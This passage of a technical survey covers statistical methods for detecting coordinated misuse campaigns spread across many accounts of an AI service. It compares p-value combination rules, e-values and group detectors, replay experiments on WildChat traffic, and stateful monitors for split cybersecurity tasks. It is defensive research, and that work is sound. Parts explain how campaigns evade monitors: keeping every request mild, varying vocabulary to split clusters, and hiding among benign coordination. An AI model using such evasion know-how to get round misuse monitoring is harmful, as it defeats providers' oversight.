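| Rule | Calculation | Combined p-value | When the false-alarm rate holds |
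|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher | sum of −2 ln *p* | 0.00005 | independence |
| Harmonic mean | 10 / (sum of 1/*p*) | 0.019 | approximately, at very small levels |
| Cauchy | average of tan(π(0.5 − *p*)) | 0.019 | independence or identical p-values; otherwise approximately, at very small levels |
| Simes | smallest value of 10 × (*i*-th smallest *p*) / *i* | 0.030 | independence and many forms of positive dependence |
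| Rüger | 2 × fifth smallest | 0.040 | any dependence |
| Bonferroni | 10 × smallest | 0.060 | any dependence |
| Corrected harmonic mean | 4.56 × harmonic mean | 0.085 | any dependence |
| Hommel | 2.93 × Simes | 0.088 | any dependence |
| Geometric mean | 2.72 × geometric mean | 0.18 | any dependence |
| Arithmetic mean | 2 × average | 0.52 | any dependence |

At a limit of 0.05, Rüger's rule rejects and Bonferroni does not, although both are valid under any dependence. Rüger's rule is more likely to reject when several p-values are fairly small, but the provider has to choose which rank to use before seeing the data.

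**Simes** multiplies each p-value by the number of accounts, divides by the p-value's rank, and takes the smallest result. Here the fourth-smallest p-value gives that result, 10 × 0.012 / 4 = 0.03. *Trade-off between validity and efficiency of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2020) explains that the test has exactly the nominal false-alarm rate under independence and stays valid under many kinds of positive dependence. This covers the 40 blocks, whose members always move together. It may not cover one person who alternates between two accounts, because more activity on one means less on the other. Hommel's rule is valid under any dependence. It multiplies the Simes value by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*, which is 2.93 for ten accounts and 9.8 for 10,000.

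**The Cauchy combination** turns each p-value into a draw from the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails. It averages the draws to get *T*, then converts *T* back to a p-value, 0.5 − arctan(*T*)/π. The average has the same distribution as a single draw whether the draws are independent or identical, so the rule is exact at both extremes. It is also exact in the 40-block example, where the average is a weighted mean of independent Cauchy draws.

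**Twice the arithmetic mean** of the p-values is a valid p-value under any dependence, and Vovk and Wang cite a proof by Rüschendorf that no smaller factor works in general. Stronger assumptions can allow a smaller factor. *Large-scale simultaneous inference under dependence* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2022) shows that for many normal scores with equal positive correlations, the plain average needs no factor at the usual significance levels.

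### The dispute over the harmonic mean

Wilson proposed the harmonic mean of p-values in 2019 as a more powerful alternative to Bonferroni for dependent tests. Jiang and colleagues use it to combine p-values from overlapping samples on the grounds that it does not require independence. But Chen and colleagues prove that the uncorrected harmonic mean gives too many false alarms even when the p-values are independent. This is because it is never above the Simes value and almost always below it, and the Simes value has exactly the right false-alarm rate under independence. Wilson also offered a corrected version, but it assumes independence and a large number of p-values.

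The error is smaller at stricter nominal rates. Yang and Xue (2026), in *Asymptotic Theory for Combining Dependent p-Values for Global Hypothesis Testing*, simulated 400 independent p-values and found that the uncorrected harmonic mean had a false-alarm rate of 8.4% at a nominal 5%, but only 1.1% at a nominal 1%. For equally correlated normal scores, Tian and colleagues derive a corrected cut-off of about α/(1 + α ln *n*) when the nominal rate α is small. With 10,000 accounts and a nominal 1%, the corrected cut-off is 0.0092. Protecting against every possible dependence would require a cut-off of about 0.0008. The uncorrected rule is therefore a reasonable approximation at strict limits under fairly ordinary dependence, but it has no general guarantee at 1% or 5%.

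### How small the level has to be

A guarantee at very small levels means that the ratio of the realised rate to the nominal rate approaches at most 1 as the nominal rate goes to zero. Until recently, most proofs of this guarantee for the Cauchy and harmonic rules assumed that extreme p-values occur nearly independently. Gui and colleagues extend the proofs to a broad range of dependence structures in which extreme p-values can occur together. In one of their examples, an unobserved event occasionally gives every test the same extreme score, and the scores are otherwise independent. This resembles the class whose teacher sometimes sets a persuasive writing exercise.

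Their theorem keeps the number of p-values fixed while the significance level α shrinks, whereas a provider has thousands of p-values and a fixed level. Yang and Xue let the number grow, but only slowly. Even for uncorrelated normal scores, their sufficient condition requires the number of p-values to grow more slowly than the square root of 1/α. Applied literally to 10,000 accounts, with constants of about 1, the condition requires a level of roughly one in 300 million, and an even smaller one if the scores are correlated.

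The simulations are much more encouraging than the theorem. Yang and Xue tested a sequence of 800 normally distributed scores, with a correlation of 0.9 between neighbours that weakened with distance. At a nominal false-alarm rate of 1%, the actual rate was 1.2% for the Cauchy rule, 1.3% for the harmonic mean and 27% for Fisher's method. In a harder case, they computed 800 approximate p-values from yes-or-no data with correlations of 0.5 between all pairs. The Cauchy rule's false-alarm rate was then 1.7% at a nominal 1%, and 10.5% at a nominal 5%. A provider with a limit of 1% or below could probably tolerate these error rates, although nobody has shown that real accounts depend on one another in these ways.

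Account p-values can also make the combined p-value too small or too large. The Cauchy and harmonic rules depend mostly on the smallest p-values, so if those are ten times too small, the combined p-value is too small by about the same factor. Yang and Xue show that such errors remain even when the accounts are independent. Accounts with few requests cause the opposite error, because many of them have no flags and therefore a p-value of exactly 1. The standard Cauchy rule turns a single p-value of 1 into minus infinity, which cancels any evidence from the other accounts. Gui and colleagues recommend versions that cut off the lower tail to avoid this.

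### Averaging e-values

An *e-value* is a non-negative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. It works like the payout on a one-dollar bet against the null hypothesis at fair odds, so a large payout is evidence against it. The probability that an e-value reaches 100 under the null hypothesis is at most 1%, since otherwise its expected value would exceed 1. *E-values as unnormalized weights in multiple testing* (2022) gives 1/√*p* − 1 as one way to convert a p-value *p* into an e-value. This formula converts a p-value of 0.01 to 9 and one of 0.5 to 0.41.

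Vovk and Wang (2019), in *E-values*, point out that the average of several e-values is also an e-value, even when they are dependent, because the expected value of an average is the average of the expected values. If the e-values are independent, their product is an e-value too. For the ten accounts above, the average is 4.8, which corresponds to a p-value of 1/4.8, or 0.21. The product is about 308, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.003.

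Changing the merging rule would not close this gap without some assumption about dependence. *Pooling Sequential Evidence Across Hypotheses* (2026) recounts that, for arbitrarily dependent e-values, the only valid merging rules that no other valid rule improves on are weighted averages, which may put some weight on the constant 1.

A provider that knows its blocks can average the e-values within each block and multiply the results across blocks. Suppose it decides in advance to give an e-value of 1.396 to any account with a p-value below 0.01 and 0.996 to every other account, so that an ordinary account's expected e-value is 1. In the 40-block example, a clean week with 80 low p-values among the 8,040 accounts and blocks gives a product of about 0.005. If a campaign adds 40 unlinked accounts, the product rises to about 4,000. This method works even when the members of a block have different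 p-values. But like collapsing, it requires the provider to know the blocks, and a campaign that forms one block counts for no more than a single account.

### The cost against a mild campaign

Tests that remain valid under any dependence lose the most power when a campaign consists of many mildly suspicious accounts. In the original example, 140 of 10,000 accounts had p-values below 0.01, and the provider expected 100. If each account gets an e-value of 100 when its p-value is at most 0.01 and zero otherwise, the average e-value is 1.4 and the combined p-value is 1/1.4, or about 0.71. If the accounts were independent, the probability of a count that high would be about 1 in 30,000.

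*Exact grid-free confidence-region computation from dependent p-value functions under arbitrary dependence* (2026) proves the general bound behind this figure. The probability that at least *k* of *n* p-values are at or below *t* is at most *nt*/*k*, because a count that reached *k* more often would have an expected value above *nt*. The bound can't be tightened without further assumptions. Accounts could, in principle, be linked so that exactly 140 have p-values at or below 0.01 in 71% of clean weeks and none do in the rest, which would still give an expected count of 100.

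The bound compares the count with the expected count, while the scan compares the surplus with its standard deviation. The bound gives a p-value of 0.01 only when the count is 100 times the expected count. The next table gives the largest p-value that 50 campaign accounts among 10,000 can have for each test to fire at a nominal 1%. It assumes that all 50 have the same p-value and that the other accounts behave as expected.

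| Test | p-value that each campaign account needs |
|---|---|
| Scan for independent accounts, cut-off 4 | 0.015 |
| Scan with the cut-off raised to 31 for the 40 blocks | 0.0003 |
| Simes, Cauchy or uncorrected harmonic mean | 0.00005 |
| Hommel | 0.000005 |
| Corrected harmonic mean | 0.000004 |
| Bonferroni | 0.000001 |
| Average of the e-values 1/√*p* − 1 | 0.000000003 |
| Twice the arithmetic mean | impossible |

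Bonferroni would often do better in practice than it does here, because real campaign accounts differ and only one has to reach its limit. But an operator who keeps every request mild can keep the p-values of all 50 accounts far above the 0.00005 limit. Only the scan designed for independent accounts then has much chance of detecting the campaign, and in the 40-block example that scan raises a false alarm in about 60% of clean weeks.

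Averaging the accounts' p-values fails because innocent accounts far outnumber the campaign's. Even if all 50 campaign accounts had p-values of zero, the average over the population would be about 0.5. Tian and colleagues prove that, for equally correlated normal scores, the power of the arithmetic and geometric means falls to their false-alarm rate as the campaign's share of the population goes to zero, however strong the signal is. These means suit problems in which several similar tests examine the same hypothesis. In Vovk and Wang's simulations of that kind of problem, the arithmetic mean did well when the tests shared most of their data.

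The Cauchy and harmonic rules have a similar limitation. Gui and colleagues prove that, at very small significance levels, these rules have more power than Bonferroni only if at least two of the strongest signals tend to be extreme together. In one of their simulations, with signals in all 100 tests and strong dependence, the combination rules had power close to 1 while Bonferroni had almost none. With only two signals, the gain was modest. A campaign of 50 accounts among 10,000 is much closer to the two-signal case, though a provider that narrows its search to one topic moves towards the case with signals in every test.

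In the 40-block example, the true chance of reaching 140 accounts in a clean week was about 10%. Assuming independence gives 1 in 30,000, and allowing for any kind of dependence gives 71%, so neither figure helps much in deciding whether to investigate. To get a better figure, a provider needs to know how its own accounts are correlated, which it could learn by resampling whole weeks of past traffic.

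## Replay experiments on real chat traffic

In a replay experiment, the researcher adds an invented campaign to recorded traffic, then runs each detector on the traffic with and without it. Resampling whole weeks of traffic requires logs of real users, which providers rarely publish. Khilar used a public set. Khilar's invented campaigns collect a model's answers to train a copy of it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes a real campaign of this kind with more than 13 million exchanges.

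### The traffic and the planted accounts

The logs come from WildChat, a service that gave people free access to OpenAI's models in return for permission to publish their conversations. *WildChat* (2024) describes the first release of about a million conversations. The release replaces each internet address with a hash, a code that hides the address but is the same each time the address appears. Khilar treats each hashed address as an account.

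This is a rough substitute for real accounts. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, removed 3,099 addresses with 677,000 conversations from a later release because the addresses probably belonged to shared networks. They also found that WildChat's users most resemble the heaviest users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Templated requests that look like software traffic surged after September 2024, just after Khilar's data end, so the replay probably contains less of this benign coordination than later traffic would.

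Khilar designed the detectors on 56 weeks of English messages from 98,331 addresses and tested them on the last 24. The test results are probably too favourable because they also guided many design choices. Khilar therefore fixed the detectors' design and ran them once on 17 later weeks, from May to September 2024, using the preceding 31 weeks as reference history. The comparison with higher criticism uses the 24 development weeks, while the best evidence for the rival detectors is from the 17 later weeks.

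Only addresses with at least 10 messages in a week count as accounts, which leaves between 64 and 364 in each test population. An average week had more than 1,700 addresses, so this rule excludes most of them, including the low-volume accounts that a patient operator would use. Fifty campaign accounts then replace ordinary ones. Together they send about 1,640 messages a week, or 33 each, which matches a typical account. They make up 14% to 50% of the population, compared with 0.05% in the earlier example.

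### Two separate failures of higher criticism

The table shows results from the development weeks at a nominal false-alarm rate of 1%. The campaign sends maths problems from a machine-generated dataset. A detection counts only if the test fires with the campaign present and does not fire without it.

| Detector | Realised false-alarm rate | Campaigns detected |
|---|---|---|
| Higher criticism on account p-values | 7.5% | at most 1% |
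| Each account tested separately | 5.3% | at most 1% |
| All messages compared with past messages (MMD) | 11.6% | 60% |
| Topic concentration of all messages together | 4.1% | 71% |
| Group detector | 0.7% | 93% |

Higher criticism would be useless at these rates. It raised an alarm in at most 8.5% of populations with a campaign, including those where it would have done so without the campaign, and in 7.5% of populations without one. If one week in 50 contains a campaign, about 2% of alarms are real, which is no better than picking weeks at random. The earlier estimate of one real alarm in five assumed a power of 0.9.

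The high false-alarm rate and the low power have different causes, so fixing one would not fix the other.

Khilar set the cut-off at the 99th percentile of the same statistic over the eight preceding weeks, so it already allowed for whatever benign coordination those weeks contained. The 7.5% is therefore not comparable with the 60% in the 40-block example, where the cut-off assumed independent accounts. It reflects how badly eight past weeks predict the next one. Topics drift, the number of active accounts changes, and a homework deadline may fall in the ninth week but in none of the previous eight. When Khilar set thresholds on early weeks and never updated them, they fired on 12% of later campaign-free weeks.

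The 7.5% false-alarm rate is also imprecise, because populations drawn from the same week tend to raise false alarms together. If two weeks out of 24 had produced all the false alarms, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 27%. A general calibration problem is more likely than bad luck, since only the group detector among the others in the table stayed below 1%.

Power is low because the campaign accounts' message volume matches that of ordinary accounts. A set of messages is concentrated on a topic if many pairs of its messages are similar. Each campaign message can be paired with 1,639 others, but only about 32 of those are in the same account. If the operator assigns messages to accounts at random, about 98% of the evidence is in pairs that span two accounts, and account p-values use none of it. The remaining evidence in each account is too weak to distinguish the account from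 those of ordinary users who like to stay on one subject.

No other rule for combining the p-values would have helped much. The campaign was not rare either, since it made up 50 of the 300 accounts. With that many, a shift of about 1.3 standard deviations would bring the expected excess to 4 at the best threshold, so the campaign accounts probably differed from ordinary ones by much less than that.

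This result depends on the account scores, which Khilar computed from message topics, without a classifier trained to recognise misuse. In the energy-price example, the classifier rates each campaign account as mildly suspicious, which gives higher criticism weak evidence to combine. The near-zero power therefore may not apply to influence operations. The calibration problem is more likely to apply, because it comes from ordinary users. Khilar also ran experiments on an image classifier, where higher criticism was sufficient when a few accounts each sent many queries.

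### How the group detector works

The group detector uses the pairs of messages that account p-values leave out. It starts by building a topic fingerprint for each account. A sentence encoder, a small language model that places texts with similar meanings close together, converts each message *x* into a vector φ(*x*). For each of 300 randomly chosen frequency vectors ω, the detector computes

ρ(ω) = sum over the account's messages of e^(−*i*ω·φ(*x*)).

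Each message contributes an arrow of length 1, whose angle depends on where the message lies along ω. The arrows point in similar directions and add up to a long one if the account keeps returning to one topic, but mostly cancel if it covers many.

The next step compares the fingerprint with recent traffic, because some topics are always popular. For an account with *k* messages, the detector computes

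*y* = Σ₀^(−1/2) (ρ − *k*μ₀) / √*k*,

where μ₀ and Σ₀ are the mean and covariance of a single message's contribution over the four preceding weeks. This subtracts what *k* ordinary messages would produce on average and rescales the rest by its usual variation. An account that sends ordinary messages then has no preferred direction, however popular its topics are.

The detector then builds a matrix with one row and one column per account. Each entry measures how far two accounts deviate from recent traffic in the same direction. If all accounts were independent, the matrix's eigenvalues would stay within a predictable range. A group with a shared topic can push one eigenvalue above that range, and the matching eigenvector gives each account a weight. The leading group is the smallest set of accounts that together carry half of the total weight.

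Finally, it scores that group by comparing its concentration at two scales:

score = log(concentration at a coarse scale) − log(concentration at a fine scale).

The coarse scale detects a shared topic, and the fine scale detects near-identical prompts. Ordinary groups often paste the same template, which raises the fine-scale concentration and lowers their score. Changes in traffic and population size affect both terms similarly, so their effects largely cancel. This probably explains why this score stayed calibrated when the others did not.

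A variant called *hollowed selection* changes how the detector chooses the group. The diagonal of the matrix measures how concentrated each account's own activity is, so a student who only asks about chemistry can dominate the leading eigenvector without resembling anyone else. Hollowed selection deletes the diagonal, scales every account's vector to the same length, and removes the movement shared across accounts that week. Another variant scores a group for each unusually large eigenvalue and keeps the highest score.

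On the held-out weeks, the basic detector found 86% of the generated-maths campaigns, the many-group variant found 97%, and hollowed selection found all of them. Their false-alarm rates were 1.8% to 1.9%, and Khilar advises providers to expect about twice the nominal rate. This is the strongest result in the study because no design choices were based on those weeks.

In the development weeks, 94% to 100% of the accounts in a flagged group belonged to the campaign, but the group contained only 6 to 15 of the campaign's 50 accounts (12% to 31%). A reviewer would still have a much better starting point than in the energy-price example, where most accounts above the threshold were ordinary.

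### What the group detector responds to

Khilar designed the score to recognise machine-generated data, but in the experiments, campaigns of maths questions written by people were easier to detect than generated ones, at 94% against 79%. The detector responds to any group of accounts that share a topic rare in ordinary traffic, whatever their purpose. For example, a legitimate customer evaluating a model by running a standard maths test from ten accounts triggered it in about 80% of development weeks and 87% of untouched weeks.

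Campaigns are harder to detect when ordinary users discuss the same subjects. In the development weeks, the basic detector found 62% of campaigns that sent generated coding tasks, 12% of those that sent real users' prompts on one narrow topic, and only 1% of those that sent a broad mix of instructions. Khilar tested no influence operations, but the narrow-topic campaigns are probably the closest to 50 accounts that ask for comments about electricity bills, because many ordinary users write about that subject too. An influence operation might still be easier to detect if its accounts share a brief that no ordinary user would follow.

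Operators who adapt to the detector, or whose earlier activity contaminated the reference history, can reduce these detection rates sharply.

### Resampling accounts and resampling weeks

Setting a threshold from single accounts drawn at random from past traffic breaks up groups that act together, just as shuffling does. In the class example, each student would still score above 0.3 in 5% of draws, but the whole class would almost never do so at once. For the 40 blocks, the standard deviation of the count below 0.01 would be about 10 under this procedure instead of 33.

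Khilar checked this on simulated users with shared topics and weekly trends. With thresholds set using single accounts, a test on the leading eigenvalue gave false alarms in 31% of populations without a campaign, and a test on all messages together gave them in all of these populations. With thresholds set using whole past populations, the combined tests had a false-alarm rate of 0.6%.

Resampling single messages has the same weakness. The MMD test in the table comes from *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026). It compares how similar messages are within each of two batches with how similar they are across the batches. Liu and colleagues set the threshold by comparing random batches from a pool of benign messages, then tested it on batches from a held-out fifth of the same source. At a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, only 0.3% of benign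 batches caused a false alarm. In Khilar's replay, a version of the same test with a nominal rate of 1% gave false alarms in 11.6% of campaign-free populations.

Random batches from one source contain no drift and no deadline weeks, so the 0.3% rate mostly shows that sampling noise rarely triggers the test. The rate is also low partly because each incoming batch's score averages 20 comparisons, while the threshold comes from single comparisons, which vary more.

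A follow-up study, *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026), found the same problem in the timing of requests. It looks for accounts whose requests interlock because the same software sends them. It estimates what chance would produce by shifting each account's activity in time by a random amount, which keeps the account's rhythm but breaks its links with other accounts. On WildChat, control groups had p-values below 0.002 at 2.3 times the expected rate. WildChat doesn't record when users sent their messages, so Khilar had to estimate the times, and the size of the error is uncertain.

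Resampling whole weeks keeps the class together, but a provider has few weeks to resample. As with reference accounts, the p-value from *n* past weeks cannot be lower than 1/(*n* + 1), so a limit of 1% requires at least 99 weeks of history, or nearly two years.

Khilar avoids this limit by drawing 40 overlapping populations from each week. Eight weeks give 320 comparisons and a smallest p-value of 1/321, or about 0.3%. But populations from the same week share news and deadlines. If the 40 were identical, the 99th percentile would be the highest value from the eight weeks, and a new campaign-free week would exceed it one time in nine, or 11%. This may explain much of the calibration failure, since every test except the group detector had a realised rate between 2.9% and 14.2%. On the untouched weeks, Khilar used the full history of 31 or more weeks. By the same reasoning, the rate there should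 be 2% to 3%, close to the 1.8% to 1.9% that occurred.

A longer history helps, although older weeks resemble the present less. Measuring a detector's false-alarm rate also takes a long time. One detector raised no false alarm in 960 campaign-free populations, but these came from only 24 weeks, so Khilar gives an upper bound of about 12% on its false-alarm rate. The bound would be 0.3% if the populations were independent.

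### The benign-coordination barrier

A detector that searches for the most coordinated group will always find one, because ordinary users coordinate too. Khilar defines the *benign-coordination barrier* as the score that the most distinctive benign group in a week exceeds with probability α, the permitted false-alarm rate. A campaign is detectable at that rate only if its score exceeds the barrier. The barrier depends only on ordinary traffic, so a provider can measure it without having seen a campaign.

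One consequence holds for every possible test. Suppose that a benign group appears in a share π of campaign-free weeks, that its requests have the same joint distribution as the campaign's, and that they are independent of the rest of the traffic. A week with the campaign then has exactly the same distribution as a campaign-free week in which the benign group appears. The test must fire equally often in both, so

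power = probability of an alarm when the benign group appears.

The weeks with the benign group make up a share π of all campaign-free weeks. Their alarms alone contribute π × power to the false-alarm rate, which is at most α. Therefore

power ≤ α/π.

The class of students behaves much like the operator's accounts in one week out of 20. If the match were exact, no test with a 1% false-alarm rate could have a power above 0.01/0.05, or 20%. If such a group appeared every other week, the limit would be 2%. The bound does not restrict power when the group appears in fewer than 1% of weeks.

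Adding account data can overcome this limit, but using a better statistic cannot. Two groups with identical prompts may have different payment methods or sign-up dates, in which case the joint distribution of prompts and account data differs between them.

Khilar's simulations show that a benign group can hide a campaign. Tests on 100 simulated accounts detected every campaign of 10,000 queries when ordinary users were independent. They detected none when each population had about one tight cluster of ten ordinary accounts. These clusters had concentration scores of 83 to 159, compared with 26 to 30 for the campaigns.

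To measure benign coordination in real traffic, Khilar divided the largest eigenvalue of the hollowed matrix by its value after shuffling messages across accounts. A ratio of 1 means accounts are no more alike than expected by chance. The ratio was 1.14 in the development weeks and 2.22 in the untouched weeks. The barrier can therefore change considerably within a few months on the same service, so a provider has to keep measuring it.

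In the follow-up on timing, Khilar examined three separate hours of logs from Chutes, a platform that runs models for paying customers and software developers. Each hour had between 1,611 and 3,069 active accounts. In one hour, 46 accounts each completed between 183 and 191 requests, almost all to the same model. Their timing and nearly equal request counts suggest that one program rotated through them. Another hour contained a similar group of 56 accounts. Nobody outside the company can tell whether these groups were legitimate.

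These groups also caused false alarms in the calibration checks. In the hour with the 46 accounts, the timing test flagged some randomly chosen sets of busy accounts, and every flagged set included members of the group. Thresholds also did not carry over from one hour to another. For busy accounts, the 99th percentile of the test statistic was about 3 in one hour and 6.7 in another. In laboratory runs, the method classified a legitimate company that spread its work over ten access keys the same way as a campaign. If such groups outnumber campaigns ten to one, only about 9% of alarms will be correct, even if the test detects every campaign and never flags unconnected users.

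### Larger populations

WildChat has too few active users per week to test a campaign at a realistic share. Khilar therefore built larger populations by pooling accounts from different weeks of the year, always with the same 50 campaign accounts and 1,640 messages. The table shows how often the basic group detector found the campaign. The thresholds were chosen afterwards to give exactly 1% false alarms, which a provider could not do in practice.

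| Accounts | Campaign share | Campaigns detected | True campaign group scores above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 80% | 100% |
| 2,500 | 2% | 42% | 100% |
| 5,000 | 1% | 15% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 0% | 100% |

The last column shows that the campaign remained distinctive enough at every size. The detector failed because it selected other accounts, usually an ordinary group that dominated the leading eigenvector.

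The many-group variant largely solved this problem, finding 93% to 100% of these campaigns in populations of up to 10,000. But this result also relied on thresholds chosen afterwards. With thresholds set in advance, the variant's best false-alarm rate was 5%. Khilar found no detector that was both calibrated and powerful at campaign shares of 2.5% or below. Pooling also makes the task easier than in reality, because accounts from different weeks rarely share a deadline or a news story.

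The matrix is more useful when the provider already knows some of the accounts. When the provider started with 30% of a campaign's accounts, adding the 50 most strongly correlated with them raised the share found to between 96% and 100%, in populations of 2,500 to 10,000. Khilar again chose the thresholds afterwards and assumed that the campaign's size was known. A provider that has linked a few accounts by payment details could use the method to look for the rest.

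### Accumulating evidence over weeks

A campaign that is too weak to detect in one week may be detectable over several. The best possible sequential test needs on average about

ln(1/α) / *D* weeks,

where *D* is the relative entropy between weekly scores with and without the campaign. It measures how much evidence an average week provides. At α = 1%, ln(1/α) is 4.6, so a campaign with *D* = 0.5 takes about nine weeks and one with *D* = 0.1 takes 46. If the campaign matches ordinary traffic exactly, *D* is zero and waiting does not help.

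Repeating a weekly test is a poor way to accumulate this evidence because false alarms accumulate too. At a realised false-alarm rate of 1.8% per week, the chance of at least one false alarm in 16 independent weeks is 25%. About a quarter of Khilar's campaign-free runs on the untouched weeks produced a false alarm within 16 weeks.

A *conformal test martingale* controls the total instead. Each week, the provider ranks the new score among past scores to get a p-value, converts it into an e-value, and multiplies the e-values. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) gives the guarantee that, if nothing has changed, the probability that the product ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, however long the monitoring lasts. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) uses the same limit of 100 to decide when a prediction model needs new training data.

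The smallest possible p-value limits how quickly the method can detect a campaign. With 320 past populations, that p-value is 1/321, which the formula Khilar uses converts to an e-value of about 9.4. Multiplying the e-values from two such weeks gives 89, and a third week brings the product above 800, so even an obvious campaign takes three weeks to detect, as it did in the replay. If each of the eight past weeks counts only once, the smallest p-value is 1/9 and the largest e-value is 1.2, so the same campaign would take half a year to detect. Khilar did not run this method with hollowed selection, the detector that performed best on the untouched weeks.

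Quiet weeks further delay detection because their e-values are usually below 1. They shrink the product, so a campaign that starts after a quiet year takes longer to reach the limit. *Retrain or not retrain* also describes the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic, which adds up products started at every past week. Its guarantee is weaker because it controls the average time to a false alarm, not the chance of ever having one. With a limit of 100, that average is at least 100 weeks.

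Both methods detect any lasting change in the scores, so a large new customer with its own template would raise the product week after week, just as a campaign would.

### Throttling accounts at random

All these thresholds depend on the past resembling the present. A provider can avoid that assumption with an experiment. After a detector flags a group, the provider slows the group down in randomly chosen weeks and checks whether other accounts become busier in those weeks. If they do, they probably share work with the group. Statisticians call this a switchback experiment, and *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) derives efficient schedules for cases in which the effect carries over into later periods.

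Khilar simulated throttling a flagged group of accounts on WildChat traffic. A coin toss decided whether to throttle the group in each of 12 weeks. Schedules that throttled the group in every week or in none were excluded, leaving 2¹² − 2 = 4,094. The simulation followed the 50 other accounts most correlated with the group and measured how many more maths messages they sent when the group was throttled, in the same week or the next. The p-value is the share of the 4,094 schedules that would have given a difference at least as large.

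This p-value is valid however much ordinary accounts drift or coordinate, because the coin tosses are independent of their behaviour. In 120 runs without any transfer of work, the test fired once at a nominal 1% significance level. When about half of the campaign's accounts were in the flagged group and the operator moved those accounts' work to the other half, the test fired in every run. When the operator dropped the work instead, there was no transfer to detect, but the campaign lost 40% of its output.

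The experiment is slow because the number of random assignments, not the number of observations, limits how small the p-value can be. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) points out that such experiments can produce many observations but few independent assignments. Six weeks allow only 62 schedules, so the smallest possible p-value is 1.6%, and a test at the 1% level needs at least seven weeks. Daily blocks would be faster, but delayed work would more often spill over into the next block.

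The main difficulty is again benign coordination, because a legitimate team that shares a task queue will also move tasks to other accounts when some slow down. In Khilar's simulations, a team of 20 accounts, half of them flagged, set off the test in 82% to 98% of runs. Throttling would also slow down about 16 to 42 legitimate accounts for each campaign detected, at the precision Khilar measured in populations of 5,000 to 7,552 accounts.

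## Controlled experiments with planted campaigns

Two other studies, like Khilar's, plant a known campaign in existing traffic, but they pool weak evidence in opposite orders. Brown and colleagues group similar transcripts, then add up the suspicion within each group. In *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse*, Guo, Hu and Zhang (2026) start from a distortion in a whole population's behaviour, then work out which accounts took part.

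### Grouping similar transcripts

Brown and colleagues study a prohibited cybersecurity task that one actor splits across many accounts, so that no single transcript reveals the aim. At modest false-positive rates, a standard monitor catches nearly all attempts that keep the task in one conversation, but only about 20% of those that split it across accounts. The proposed replacement is "stateful", meaning that it remembers earlier requests from all accounts. It handles each new request as follows:

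1. The standard monitor gives the request a suspicion score.
2. An embedding model converts the request and its conversation into a vector, and the system compares this vector with the centre of every existing cluster of earlier requests.
3. If the nearest centre is similar enough, the request joins that cluster and moves its centre slightly. Otherwise it starts a new cluster.
4. The cluster adds the request to a list sorted by suspicion score and drops exact duplicates.
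5. The system decides whether the case needs a review. One trigger is a high score for the request itself. The other is accumulated evidence in the cluster: the sum of its *k* highest scores must exceed a threshold, and at least *k* earlier entries must each exceed a minimum score.
6. If either trigger applies, a language model reads the request alongside the cluster's most suspicious entries and decides whether to allow or refuse it.

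The prompt for the final step instructs the model to give more weight to a pattern that recurs across sessions than to repetition within one session. The method is fast enough for live traffic because it compares each request with cluster centres instead of with every earlier transcript. Only about 1% of requests go to the reviewing model, so the added delay is negligible for the rest.

### Results on simulated traffic

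Brown and colleagues built each test stream by planting a campaign at random among benign transcripts from coding agents and web chat. They used either 10 or 100 benign conversations for each harmful one, for example 27,200 benign and 272 harmful. They tested 50 split tasks and repeated the evaluation with five samples of benign traffic. A campaign counts as caught if the monitor refuses at least one of its harmful requests. The false-positive rate is the share of benign conversations that receive a refusal.

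| Benign conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful, looser setting | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 | Standard, looser setting | 85.0% | 9.01% |

The stateful monitor also had a shorter time to detection (TTD99). With 100 benign conversations per harmful one, it took 25.4 harmful turns, compared with 37.2 for a standard monitor that caught 68.3% of campaigns. TTD99 counts a missed campaign at its full length, so part of the improvement comes from catching more campaigns rather than catching the same ones sooner.

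Brown and colleagues report that the advantage over the standard monitor narrows as benign traffic grows. The table doesn't show this directly, because the false-positive rates differ between the two traffic levels. It does show that detection gets harder. To catch about 85% of campaigns, the stateful monitor has to refuse about 3% of benign conversations in the lighter traffic and 4.3% in the heavier traffic. Even the heavier traffic makes detection easier than in the earlier example with 100,000 accounts, where only one account in 2,000 belonged to the operator.

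These false-positive rates are measured per conversation, so they are not comparable with the false-alarm rate of a population test. At 1.47%, the monitor would wrongly refuse about 400 of 27,200 benign conversations. If a provider treated any refusal as a sign of a campaign, it would get an alarm in almost every period. The false-positive rate might be somewhat lower in traffic without a campaign, because some benign conversations in these streams may have shared a cluster with the planted campaign.

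Six people then spent two months trying to defeat the monitor, with full access to its scores and clusters. They found that using different vocabulary for each part of a task could put the parts in neighbouring clusters, which delayed the review. The final version therefore checks each request against several related clusters. The exercise also produced some evidence that the benefit comes from pooling across sessions. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions, but a longer history within the same conversation stopped helping after a few thousand tokens (word fragments).

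### Top scores compared with a threshold scan

Like a threshold scan, the stateful monitor can raise an alarm from several moderate scores. But a sum of top scores isn't corrected for chance, so it tends to rise with cluster size. Suppose 5% of benign requests score above 0.3, and a cluster needs five such requests to trigger a review. A cluster of 20 independent benign requests will trigger one about once in 400 times, but a cluster of 200 will do so 97% of the time. This probably helps explain why the advantage narrows in heavier traffic. Large clusters contain many benign requests that look mildly suspicious, and these can displace the campaign's requests from the evidence that the reviewing model reads.

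A mild campaign can also leave the sum of the top *k* scores unchanged. In the energy-price example, the number of accounts scoring above 0.3 rises from about 100 to 128, and a scan can use that rise. But if *k* is 10 and none of the operator's accounts is among the ten most suspicious, the sum does not change.

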